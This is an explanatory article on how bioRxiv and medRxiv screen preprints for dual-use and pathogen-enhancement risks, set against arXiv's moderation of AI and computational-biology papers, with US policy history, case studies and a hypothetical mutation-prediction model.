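# Biosecurity screening at bioRxiv and medRxiv compared with arXiv's handling of AI papers

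## What counts as dangerous in a preprint

A preprint is a complete research manuscript that its authors make public before, or without, peer review by a journal. Most preprints are on servers, which are websites where anyone can read them for free. bioRxiv carries biology, and medRxiv carries clinical and public-health research. arXiv carries physics, mathematics, computer science and some related fields, including quantitative biology. Most papers on artificial intelligence appear on arXiv.

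None of these servers reviews papers as a journal does. In peer review, an editor sends the manuscript to specialists, who spend weeks or months judging whether the methods support the conclusions. Screening, which arXiv calls moderation, is a quicker check in which the server's staff and volunteers decide whether to post a paper, not whether it is correct. The founders of bioRxiv won over wary journal editors partly by keeping screening separate from peer review. Sever (2026), in *Preprints of pandemic potential*, recalls assuring publishers that the server would distribute papers and leave evaluation to others. Screeners may still have to judge whether a paper is dangerous, which can mean two quite different things.

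### Who runs the servers

The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 on a computer under a desk at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It received about ten papers a month then. It now averages 24,000 a month, though recent months have often passed 30,000, and a staff of nearly 30 runs the site. Cornell University hosted arXiv for most of its life, until 1 July 2026, when arXiv became an independent non-profit corporation with Cornell and the Simons Foundation, a private research funder, as its founding members. The New York staff still work from Cornell's offices there, and authors submit papers as before.

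bioRxiv opened in 2013 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York State, where Richard Sever and John Inglis modelled it on arXiv. Plenty of biologists thought their field too messy and too competitive to do without the filter of peer review. One publishing executive told the founders that they were giving "a loaded gun to a toddler". On clinical research the founders themselves held back, because patients and doctors act on clinical findings. Sever mentions the havoc that followed Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, since retracted, which suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. (A peer-reviewed journal, *The Lancet*, had published it.) Only in 2019 did the laboratory, Yale University and the medical publisher BMJ launch medRxiv, with stricter checks than bioRxiv's.

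bioRxiv and medRxiv moved in 2025 to openRxiv, a non-profit set up to run them. Sever, who now works there, estimates that a preprint costs tens of dollars, compared with thousands for a journal article. This low cost is a large part of the appeal of preprints, but it also limits how much expert time each submission can get.

### Misuse and misleading claims

Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, examined the servers' published policies. medRxiv's staff screened for material that could endanger "the health of individual patients or the public", and the policy gave studies describing dual-use research as an example. bioRxiv's wording was "a health or biosecurity risk". Each phrase covers two kinds of harm that work in nearly opposite ways.

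Research that can be misused is dangerous because its results are correct. The genome of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic has long been public, and scientists can learn from it why that virus was so deadly. But Smith and Sandbrink point out that the same sequence becomes more useful to an attacker as more people gain the means to synthesise viruses. A risk that arises from spreading true information is usually called an information hazard.

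The other harm comes from results that are wrong or released before anyone has tested them properly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, bioRxiv and medRxiv received a run of doubtful papers that used only computational (*in silico*) work to predict that various remedies would treat the disease. No one could use such a paper to make a weapon, but people might well take the remedy or buy up a drug that other patients needed. Sever and colleagues decided to refuse all COVID treatment predictions of this kind. Many scientists and clinicians approved, on the ground that serious researchers would have laboratory results to add, though one eminent biologist called the team "wimps" for the decision.

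That rule is not a precedent for screening hazardous AI models. The servers refused those papers because the predictions were probably unreliable, whereas a model that designed harmful biological agents would be more worrying the more reliable it was.

Peer review also works differently for the two harms. If a drug prediction is unsound, competent referees have a fair chance of noticing, so it makes sense to send the authors to a journal first. Both servers label such papers "better after peer review" (BAPR). Some years before the pandemic, Sever told a US government advisory board that papers on the creation of pandemic-capable pathogens would fall into the same category. But a referee who finds such a paper sound has confirmed the hazard. Peer review helps with these papers only if the journal also considers security, and Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) note in *Rapid Proliferation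 of Pandemic Research* that only a minority of life-science journals have a policy for assessing dual-use risks.

### What the US rules cover

Much of the vocabulary for misuse comes from American research funding policy. The two standard definitions are in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024).

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to do serious harm. The harm may be to public health, crops and animals, the environment or national security. "Reasonably" means that specialists in the field think the outcome has a non-trivial likelihood. They need not be confident of it, but an outcome they consider technically possible yet highly unlikely does not count.

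A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) is an organism, whereas dual use research of concern (DURC) is a kind of research. Experiments must have made the pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading existing immunity, to the point where it may pose a significant threat. It must also be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause moderate to severe disease. A virus collected from nature is not a PEPP, however deadly.

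DURC is the more useful idea for anyone screening manuscripts because it depends on what a reader could do with the paper. But the 2024 policy's duties were narrower than the definition. Outside PEPP work, they applied only to research that involved particular pathogens or toxins and was likely to produce one of nine outcomes, such as increased transmissibility or resistance to treatment. Researchers whose work fell under the policy needed an approved plan for reducing the risks of both running the experiments and communicating the results.

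The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), in which he blamed the previous administration for lax oversight of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight. *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) gives China and Iran as examples of countries of concern. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then suspended its funding for all other projects that met the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, according to a notice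 the University of Maine forwarded to its researchers.

The order also gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that it was unclear whether the old distinction between DURC and gain-of-function research would remain.

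It did not, at least on paper. The replacement took more than fourteen months, and the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, is the policy that applies in late 2026. Neither DURC nor PEPP is among its defined terms. The central category is now dangerous gain-of-function research, which has two parts:

- the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes with a biological agent, most of them familiar from the 2024 list;
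- it could result in "significant negative societal consequences", which may include an information hazard.

Federal agencies may not fund such research, and an independent review body must first assess any project that might meet the definition. The policy no longer limits the category to a list of pathogens, a change its drafters describe as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach. This makes the definition vaguer. Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), and even some who want tighter regulation fear that the wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support.

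The policy is not yet fully in place. It gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, although another passage allows 180 days, which would mean mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already identified as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH has set its own requirements. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page describes those projects as still paused.

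The policy requires very little of preprint servers. Its binding duties fall on investigators, research institutions and funding agencies. Under it, "publication outlets" should consider setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and journal editors could consider examining such manuscripts more strictly than usual, but it requires neither. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal preparedness agency ASPR, also states that the government does not intend to impede researchers from publishing basic or applied work.

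Purely computational research faces even fewer restrictions. The 2026 U.S. policy does not prohibit it, even when scientists use software to design novel biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a list of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. A team that builds a design model but does no laboratory work is therefore mostly outside the policy, though the White House plans an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

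### How publication became a checkpoint

Ideally, someone spots a dangerous project when it is still a grant proposal. But Musunuri and colleagues argue that many concerns surface only when researchers write up their results for release, so journals began handling security questions.

The best-known case began in 2011, after two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan submitted its paper to *Nature*. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, made a non-binding recommendation that the journals publish the general findings but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and recommended publication, and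 both papers appeared that year.

A dispute over botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, had the opposite outcome. Two manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* described a new form of the toxin. After editors, authors and several US government agencies consulted one another, the journal published the papers in 2014 without the key gene sequences, the part most useful for producing the toxin.

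Redaction of this kind is rare. Musunuri and colleagues list other controversies, over the reconstructed 1918 virus, another strain of bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox (a relative of smallpox), all of which eventually ended in a decision to publish. They also mention a journal that rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax for security reasons. These cases offer little evidence that journals stop much dangerous research from coming out. Journal review did give outsiders time, months in the bird flu case, to ask for changes to a finished text before it became public.

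Preprints can remove that interval. Authors can post a manuscript before any journal editor has seen it, and editors may later debate a version that differs from the one thousands of people have already downloaded. Musunuri and colleagues write that information hazards on public servers cannot be redacted once they are posted. If the bird flu papers had been posted as preprints in 2011, any details the board wanted to withhold would already have been public.

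Authors can also choose where to post. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening or moderation before making a paper public, and the rest did none. A researcher who wants a paper in *Nature* has to satisfy *Nature*'s editors, but a preprint gains little from being on one server over another, so an impatient author has little reason to stay with a stricter one. Smith and Sandbrink concede that journals never controlled every route to the public. Scientists have always been able to put results on a personal website or present them at a conference.

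The loss matters more when nobody has checked the work earlier, and in most countries nobody seems to have. Musunuri and colleagues listed the ten countries with the most journal articles on COVID-19 up to July 2021, along with each country's score, from 0 to 100, for national oversight of dual-use research and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The United States scored 50. Britain, Canada and Australia scored about 33, and the other six, including China, Germany and France, scored zero. A team in one of those six could have planned, funded and finished a hazardous study without any official having to consider its potential for misuse. If the team then posted a preprint, the server's screeners would have been the first outsiders with a chance to object.

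## How bioRxiv and medRxiv screen a submission

bioRxiv's screeners usually take a day or two over a manuscript. Staff check it, a volunteer scientist looks at it, and senior people discuss anything doubtful. medRxiv has the same two stages, with extra checks for research on patients. bioRxiv (2022) and medRxiv (2022) described their procedures in matching notices on 13 June 2022.

### From submission to posting

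Authors first make declarations about competing interests, participants' consent, plagiarism, trial registration and ethics approval, as Sever (2023) listed for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in *Responsible Stewardship of Preprints*. None of these declarations concerns misuse. Smith and Sandbrink have suggested that servers also require authors to declare that a paper has no dual-use potential, and reject papers without this declaration.

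In-house staff then check that the submission is complete and is the right kind of article. bioRxiv accepts research papers with data and turns away reviews, opinion pieces and stand-alone protocols. A paper about new software must include results, such as examples of the program's output, so a team can post a paper on a biological AI model if it includes results from the model. The ban on stand-alone protocols probably helps security by keeping out some step-by-step instructions, but authors can still put the same instructions in a full research paper. Software also compares the text with material already online to catch plagiarism and papers that have appeared elsewhere.

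Unpaid affiliates do the second check. At bioRxiv they are scientists who lead their own research groups, and at medRxiv they are clinicians and other health professionals. They mainly consider whether the manuscript is biological (or health) research and whether posting it as a preprint could harm the public. An affiliate who is worried flags the paper for staff to discuss.

A doubtful paper can be escalated, or passed upwards, at any stage. The server's content team discusses it first and may bring in the founders, individual affiliates or outside advisers. When medRxiv launched, escalation had two fixed levels. According to Rawlinson (2019), in *Preprints in medicine*, the paper went first to an experienced clinician-editor and then to medRxiv's leadership. The leadership was a team of six from the three founding organisations. MDedge's *Preprints come to medicine* reported that this team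 would make the final decision on any paper that raised concerns.

The staff can then post the paper, return it to the authors with concerns to address, or decline it as "better after peer review" (BAPR). About 5% of bioRxiv submissions failed to meet its criteria in 2022. That figure covers all refusals, including out-of-scope papers, and bioRxiv gave no separate figure for biosecurity. Screening typically took 24 to 48 hours at bioRxiv and two to four days at medRxiv, or longer if a paper needed discussion.

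medRxiv's extra time goes partly on protecting patients. Its staff look for details of ethics approval or an exemption, and for a registration number if the researchers assigned people to a treatment or other intervention. They also ask authors to remove anything that could identify a participant, such as an exact age or a travel history. These rules do little about misuse. One that might is the requirement that papers be in English, because medRxiv can only screen for dangerous content in that language. Supplementary files go online as the authors supplied them, provided the screeners can easily open them.

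The servers can do much less about a paper once it is posted, so they depend mostly on the check beforehand. When an author withdraws a medRxiv preprint, the server adds a notice and a watermark, but the original stays available. medRxiv has removed papers for legal or safety reasons in "extremely rare cases", and Sever's slides list biosecurity as a ground for takedown. Rawlinson warned that a takedown does not guarantee that the record disappears, since other services may already have indexed or copied the paper.

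### What the screeners look for

medRxiv's guidance for authors, in its mid-2024 version, named "studies describing dual-use research of concern" in the same sentence as work that could undermine accepted advice on infection, immunisation and treatment. An affiliate has to watch for both.

The 2022 notices gave more guidance on misleading claims than on misuse. Neither mentioned pathogen research among its reasons for escalating a paper. bioRxiv's example of a harmful conclusion was a paper disputing the link between tobacco and cancer, and medRxiv's example was a paper that might make people less willing to follow important public health measures.

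The founders had misuse in mind. Rawlinson put dual-use research first in her list of "do no harm" concerns in 2019, and Sever's slides for the biosecurity board included gain-of-function work, dual-use research of concern and pathogens of pandemic potential. But they often explained their caution with a reason that applies only to misleading research. Theodora Bloom, another medRxiv co-founder, told MDedge that screeners would ask whether a preprint could put public health at risk if it turned out to be wrong. Six founders grouped biosecurity threats with papers that might endanger individuals or public health measures in BMJ's *Pandemic preprints* (2021), and said they declined all of these because of the danger "if the conclusions were to turn out to be wrong".

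Rawlinson's slides contained a better question, which was whether sharing the paper now has any benefit over waiting for peer review. Screeners can apply it both to papers that may be wrong and to papers whose accurate findings could cause harm.

Smith and Sandbrink found no public explanation of what bioRxiv would count as a biosecurity risk. One possible reason to keep the details private came up in the discussion of *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening* (2022), a forum proposal to help preprint servers vet papers. A commenter pointed out that specific, well-known criteria could direct less sophisticated attackers to the topics experts find most dangerous. But without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard is careful or loose. The proposal's author also quoted Sever as saying that dual-use screening "already happens to an extent", and other public descriptions that year were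 not much more precise.

### Pathogen papers before and during the pandemic

Smith and Sandbrink report that when medRxiv launched, a co-founder expected that the server would "almost certainly not post" studies of pathogens that could cause harm. In 2021 the founders, writing for both servers, said they had declined work involving pathogens of pandemic potential. Yet Smith and Sandbrink found several papers on virus engineering on bioRxiv and inferred "a fairly permissive standard". These accounts could both be true, since scientists also engineer viruses to make vaccines and gene therapies, and the screeners may have refused only a narrower group of experiments.

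COVID-19 made the old rule hard to keep. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, asked what "pathogen of pandemic potential" could mean when the pathogen was already causing a pandemic. Many laboratories had switched to studying the new coronavirus, and Sever recalls a worry that one of them might do something unacceptable by accident or through ignorance. He and his colleagues held a call with Vinson's team and with specialists including Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist. Lipsitch and Casadevall, and later Mike Imperiale, agreed to advise the servers on borderline papers.

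The founders decided to make an exception for work on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, because they thought knowledge about its variants should spread quickly. They would still screen every COVID-19 paper for DURC and continue to decline comparable studies of other pathogens.

Sever wrote in 2026 that "in the end, there were few issues." He added that infecting a few billion people was enhancing the virus more than any experiment described in a paper the servers were likely to receive. That is a fair point about SARS-CoV-2, but it would not apply to a virus that had yet to spread among people. Sever was also recalling a system he ran, and he does not say how many papers went to the advisers or how many they advised against. "Few issues" could mean that few worrying papers arrived, or that the screeners recognised only a few.

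The servers were stricter about treatments. Under the COVID-era ban on purely computational predictions, authors who predicted that a substance would treat the disease had to add results from cells, tissue or living organisms. The substances in these papers ranged from herbal remedies to dangerous chemicals. The founders said a preprint server could not give the computations the detailed expert review they needed. Screeners could apply the rule by checking for laboratory results, without judging the computation. The rule covered only COVID-19, and the servers still welcomed computational work that was not about treatments. They also tended to send papers on the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines to journals first, especially early in the vaccination campaigns, and the founders asked readers whether this was right.

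Misuse of computational biology needed a different rule, and the servers have now at least committed publicly to screening for it. openRxiv stated in *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (20 October 2026) that "dedicated human experts" screen potential DURC, including *in silico* work with potential biosecurity risks. It may decide that such a paper is better shared after peer review. This goes further than the July 2026 US policy, which does not regulate most purely computational research.

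openRxiv uses automated tools as well, but its staff make all the decisions, with advice from affiliates, and authors can appeal. It has also set up a working group on *in silico* research. The servers have not yet had the flood of AI-assisted papers that other archives report, though the number is rising. openRxiv did not say who the experts are, how many there are, or what would lead them to turn down a paper describing an AI model.

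### How much dual-use material gets through

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for dual-use material in papers that bioRxiv had already posted. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,361 (4.5%). The search terms, which included the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins, came from the 2024 US policy and a control list kept by the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls.

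The team then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025, score the 1,000 most recent of these papers from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered DURC and three covered enhanced pathogens (PEPPs). The other five, which the team called governance criteria, covered practical details such as lethal doses or production methods. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The team flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

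They flagged 232 papers. Of these, 114 reached the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a PEPP criterion and 53 on a governance criterion. Fifty-six papers reached it for both DURC and PEPP, and 13 for all three.

If the sample is typical of the 2,361 papers, the same method would flag about 550 of them. That is 1% of all the preprints in the study, or roughly five a week over two years. The DURC criteria alone would flag about 270 papers, or two to three a week. A small group of specialists could read that many. But the sample was the most recent papers, not a random selection, and a keyword search misses any abstract that describes a worrying experiment without using the keywords.

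Sharma and colleagues state plainly that they are not calling the flagged preprints dangerous. A score of 3 required only "clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence", and the model could infer a concern from the type of experiment. The team's instructions to the model included a worked example, a study comparing how H5N1 bird flu strains from humans, cattle and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. The team gave the study a 3 for enhancement, enough to flag it, on the ground that differences in transmission imply potential for adaptation. However, unaltered natural strains are not PEPPs. The team also describes a flagged paper on a bat coronavirus that they regard as legitimate public health research and that the peer-reviewed journal *PLOS Pathogens* has published.

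Checks on the method gave mixed results. 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had left out scored close to zero, and 500 random arXiv papers scored even lower, so the scoring did separate relevant papers from irrelevant ones. But when the team had a second model, gpt-oss:120b, score the keyword-matched papers, the average was 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flagged papers probably depends heavily on the choice of model.

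GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs. The team measured agreement between its three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.80 is reliable and 0.67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and eight reached 0.67, one of them only by rounding. Agreement was worst on routes for making or acquiring dangerous agents (0.33) and on details relevant to weapons (0.40), which are especially important in a security review. The criteria are also labelled inconsistently, so readers cannot be sure which agreement score belongs to which criterion. In the chart of DURC scores, for example, the fourth criterion is a change in the range of hosts a pathogen can infect, but in the table of agreement scores it is enhanced transmissibility. Several others differ in the same way.

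The study shows that papers on these subjects appear on bioRxiv regularly, so its screeners cannot be refusing everything that touches on dangerous pathogens. It does not show how often screening fails. No large panel of experts checked the model's scores, and the model's input excluded methods sections, supplementary files and code, where the most usable detail tends to be. The team also had only posted papers, so it could not tell how many worse ones bioRxiv had refused, if any. Screeners may also have examined some of the 232 and reasonably let them through.

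### The Boston University preprint

One posted paper did cause a public row. On 14 October 2022, a team led by Mohsan Saeed at Boston University posted a bioRxiv preprint about a chimeric coronavirus, which combined parts of two strains. The researchers had given an early strain of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron's spike protein to find out why Omicron caused milder disease. Three days later, the *Daily Mail* reported that they had created a deadly new strain with an 80% kill rate.

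That figure came from mice bred to be highly susceptible to the virus. According to Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*, eight of the ten mice given the hybrid died or had to be killed, while the original strain killed all six mice that received it. The university called the coverage "false and inaccurate" in The Brink's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022). It said its own biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work, and that the experiments had made the virus less dangerous.

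Whether that is right depends on which virus the hybrid is compared with. It was less lethal in mice than the original virus but more lethal than Omicron. David Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, found the research valuable but worried about a virus that could evade many antibodies, as Omicron does, and cause worse disease than the Omicron then circulating. Jesse Bloom, an evolutionary virologist in Seattle, considered the experiments relatively low-risk because newer variants had already outcompeted both parent strains and the hybrid would be unlikely to spread widely if it escaped.

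Officials were more concerned with what the university had told them. Emily Erbelding of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had given the team grants, said the researchers should have specified the work. CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions* reported that NIAID would then probably have convened a committee to weigh the risks and benefits. The university replied that it had no duty to disclose the experiments. It said that it had paid for them itself, that NIAID's money had only helped to develop the tools, and that the work involved no gain of function. NIH, NIAID's parent agency, agreed that it had not funded the specific experiments but looked into whether they still fell under its oversight. The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* reported that the university later confirmed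 it had funded the study and said the authors would correct their funding citations.

The federal guidance was unclear, and Gillum and Vogel (2022) described both agencies and institutions as struggling to interpret it. Zimmer noted in *Lab Manipulations of Covid Virus Fall Under Murky Government Rules* that the government had not publicly objected to several similar coronavirus experiments it had funded, including one by its own scientists. Such uncertainty can also keep useful results from being published. Ho told reporters that he had withheld findings on mutations that help the virus escape antibody drugs, partly because he worried about how NIAID officials would react. Some of those mutations later appeared in offshoots of Omicron.

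bioRxiv does not seem to have commented publicly on the paper. Its policy at the time allowed SARS-CoV-2 research after a check for DURC, so the screeners may have considered the experiments and found them acceptable, or they may have missed the issue. If the university and its funder could not agree on whether the work needed special review, an affiliate with a day or two could hardly have settled it. The preprint did bring the experiments to NIAID's attention, through the press coverage, but by then the work was finished and anyone could read it. *Nature* published the study on 11 January 2023, as Achenbach (2023), in *Coronavirus 'chimera' made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly*, reported, about three months after bioRxiv had posted it.

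## How arXiv moderates an AI paper

arXiv's moderators are volunteers who hold the highest degree in their field, usually a doctorate. They look at each submission before the public can see it and decide whether it belongs on the server and in which category. They can move a paper to another category or decline it, but they do not send the authors comments. The affiliates at bioRxiv do a similar job and also consider whether posting the paper could harm the public. Nothing in arXiv's published rules requires its moderators to do the same.

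### Grounds for refusal

In November 2026, arXiv's published reasons for declining a paper were:

- poor scholarly standards, such as careless preparation or unprofessional language;
- a lack of interest or originality, as well as plagiarism, falsified content and misrepresented data;
- the wrong type of content;
- the wrong format;
- images likely to cause egregious offence;
- a subject that arXiv does not cover;
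- several submissions so similar that they should be one paper;
- material that the author has no right to license;
- too many submissions from one author.

According to its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv does not usually accept patent applications, presentation slides, course projects, undergraduate research, proposals for future research or standalone supplementary material. A team therefore cannot normally post a set of instructions by itself, but it can include the instructions in a complete article.

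None of these grounds concerns dual use, safety or security. The closest is the rule on images, which covers obscenity and violence. A paper would not break any published rule by describing a sound method for making a virus more dangerous.

arXiv could still refuse such a paper. Its list gives only examples, and it may decline any submission at its sole discretion, even one that a journal has already published. It has made no public commitment to look for hazards.

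arXiv's code of conduct does not fill the gap. Authors, moderators and staff must uphold honesty and "ethics based on community and academic standards", and anyone who breaks the code risks a warning or suspension. Someone could argue that releasing a dangerous method recklessly is unethical by those standards, but the code does not mention the possibility. It uses the word "safe" only about an environment in which people can express diverse views. Moderators also have guidelines that they open through their own accounts, so private instructions on hazardous papers may exist.

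### Curbs on AI-written papers

arXiv does filter what it receives, and it tightened its entry rules four times between autumn 2025 and October 2026. Gault (2026) describes the changes as part of a long battle with AI-generated "slop".

The first change covered review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Since autumn 2025, authors in computer science have had to show that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted such a paper. According to The Decoder, arXiv complained that many of the reviews were little more than an "annotated bibliography", and that reviews had become one of the easiest things for AI "paper factories" to produce. In January 2026, arXiv also began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author, where previously an academic email address had been enough.

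In May, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Authors may still use AI tools if they report any significant use and take responsibility for the whole paper. According to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted in CERN Courier (2026), the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check the output, such as citations to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the language model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) but warned that arXiv might find it impossible to police at scale. A fluent AI-written paper with real references would probably not be caught.

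The latest change, on 1 October 2026, limits each author to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called it a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled to 40,363 in September 2026.

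September's submissions came to about 1,350 a day and generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time with poor papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. AI papers account for much of the growth. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years. (Gault gives a sixfold rise for the whole of computer science, which is hard to reconcile with a total that only doubled.)

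arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The number might have been higher without the limit, which affects only authors who would have submitted more than two papers. Avasthi, an open-science advocate and early supporter of bioRxiv, objects that rejected papers count towards the limit. She also argues that the volunteers' available time now determines how much science enters the record each month.

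All four measures deal with quality and workload. A hazardous paper from an established laboratory would pass them all, since its authors could easily get an endorsement, would cite real papers and might submit only once that year. The extra volume probably also makes a busy moderator less likely to notice a danger that nobody had asked about.

### The paper that bioRxiv refused

In 2022, Smith and Sandbrink found that arXiv's account of its moderation, unlike the policies of bioRxiv and medRxiv, did not mention dual use, safety or security, and it still does not. They read the three servers' submission guidelines, moderation policies and frequently asked questions, and searched for each server's name together with words such as "dual-use" and "dangerous".

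They thought the omission might matter because arXiv accepts quantitative biology and so might post data or models that bioRxiv or medRxiv had rejected for security reasons. arXiv was already an important outlet for pandemic research. Caixin's *Preprint Platforms Tighten Rules to Deter Bad Coronavirus Research* (2020) counted 867 coronavirus papers on arXiv in May 2020, against 633 on bioRxiv and 2,618 on medRxiv.

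Smith and Sandbrink knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv declined over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. They do not name it, but they cite a *Nature* news story from May 2020. Caixin's summary of a *Nature* report from that month seems to describe the same case. A researcher in the United States submitted a manuscript to bioRxiv in April, and the server rejected it because it relied solely on computation to predict COVID-19 treatments.

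One paper posted to arXiv on 15 April 2020 fits that description. *Network Medicine Framework for Identifying Drug Repurposing Opportunities for COVID-19* (Morselli Gysi, Do Valle and colleagues, 2020) used artificial intelligence and network analysis to rank 6,340 drugs by how well they might work against the virus. It may be the paper that bioRxiv refused, but the only evidence is its subject and date.

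Whichever paper it was, the harm at issue was misleading medical advice, not misuse. A bioRxiv co-founder told *Nature* that many such papers made claims that seemed too speculative. The concern was reasonable, since Morselli Gysi and colleagues reported in the August 2020 revision of their paper that no single method gave consistently reliable results, although combining the methods did better. The case shows that authors can get a refused paper posted on arXiv, but it doesn't show how arXiv would treat a paper that bioRxiv had refused because of possible misuse.

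arXiv did take a precaution against misleading claims about COVID-19. Its page for the drug-ranking paper has a warning that such papers are not peer-reviewed and that no one should rely on them without context to guide medical practice. A warning like this may lead readers to give a speculative claim less weight, but it does nothing to prevent misuse.

### One invented paper at three servers

Suppose a university team trains a model to predict which mutations help a virus evade antibodies. The model learns from public data from experiments in which researchers mutated viruses thousands of times and recorded the effects. Smith and Sandbrink point out that such data are important for vaccine design but could also help someone enhance a pathogen. The team checks its predictions against known variants of SARS-CoV-2, then applies the model to a bird flu virus that does not yet spread among people.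 The team does no laboratory work, and its manuscript links to the code.

bioRxiv's policy allows the team to submit, because the manuscript is a complete biological study with results from the model. The pandemic-era ban on computational treatment predictions does not apply, since the model predicts mutations and not remedies. The paper would then go to the experts who, under openRxiv's October 2026 statement, screen computational work for biosecurity risks.

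We can only infer how those experts would decide. They would probably accept the SARS-CoV-2 results. In June 2020, bioRxiv posted a large study of how mutations in the virus's spike protein affect its binding to the receptor it uses to enter human cells. The bird flu predictions would be less likely to be accepted, because the founders made their pandemic exception only for SARS-CoV-2. The screeners might ask the team to remove those predictions, or decline the paper as "better after peer review".

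medRxiv would probably turn the paper away before considering misuse, because it takes research on human health and excludes preclinical work. A model tested only on viral sequences is likely to fall outside that scope. If the team had compared the predictions with blood samples from vaccinated people, the paper might qualify. medRxiv would then ask for evidence of ethics approval, and its screeners would check for dual-use research of concern. medRxiv also turns away announcements of software or algorithms that lack detailed methods, so a team that left out its methods for security reasons could fail that requirement.

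At arXiv, the team could file the paper under quantitative biology and also list it under machine learning, as Morselli Gysi and colleagues did with theirs. Under the published rules, moderators would check that it was complete, original, of interest to researchers and in the right category, so arXiv would probably post it, including the bird flu predictions. A more accurate model would also strengthen the paper's case for novelty and significance, so arXiv's existing checks would tend to favour the more hazardous version of the paper.

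A moderator who saw the danger could raise it, and arXiv could use its general discretion to decline the paper. No published rule sets out who would make that decision or by what standard. If bioRxiv had already refused the paper, the moderators might not know. arXiv warns authors to expect closer scrutiny if it has delayed or declined their earlier work, but it does not mention refusals by other servers.

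Under the 2025 rule on computer science papers, a position paper arguing that such models are too dangerous to publish would need peer-reviewed acceptance before arXiv would take it in that field, but a paper presenting the model itself would not.

Even if arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv all refused the paper, the team could still release the model through a separate repository such as GitHub, which is how researchers usually share code.

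### Taking a paper down

If a virologist spots the danger after the paper is posted, medRxiv's rare exception for legal or safety reasons might allow its removal, though medRxiv does not explain whether any past removals involved misuse.

arXiv treats a posted paper as part of the permanent scholarly record. It considers a request for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to the licence. The virologist's request would not meet that condition, and neither would a request from the authors if they came to regret posting. However, arXiv also reserves the right to remove any content, and it may withdraw a paper that violates its policies or add a note about the concern to the paper's listing.

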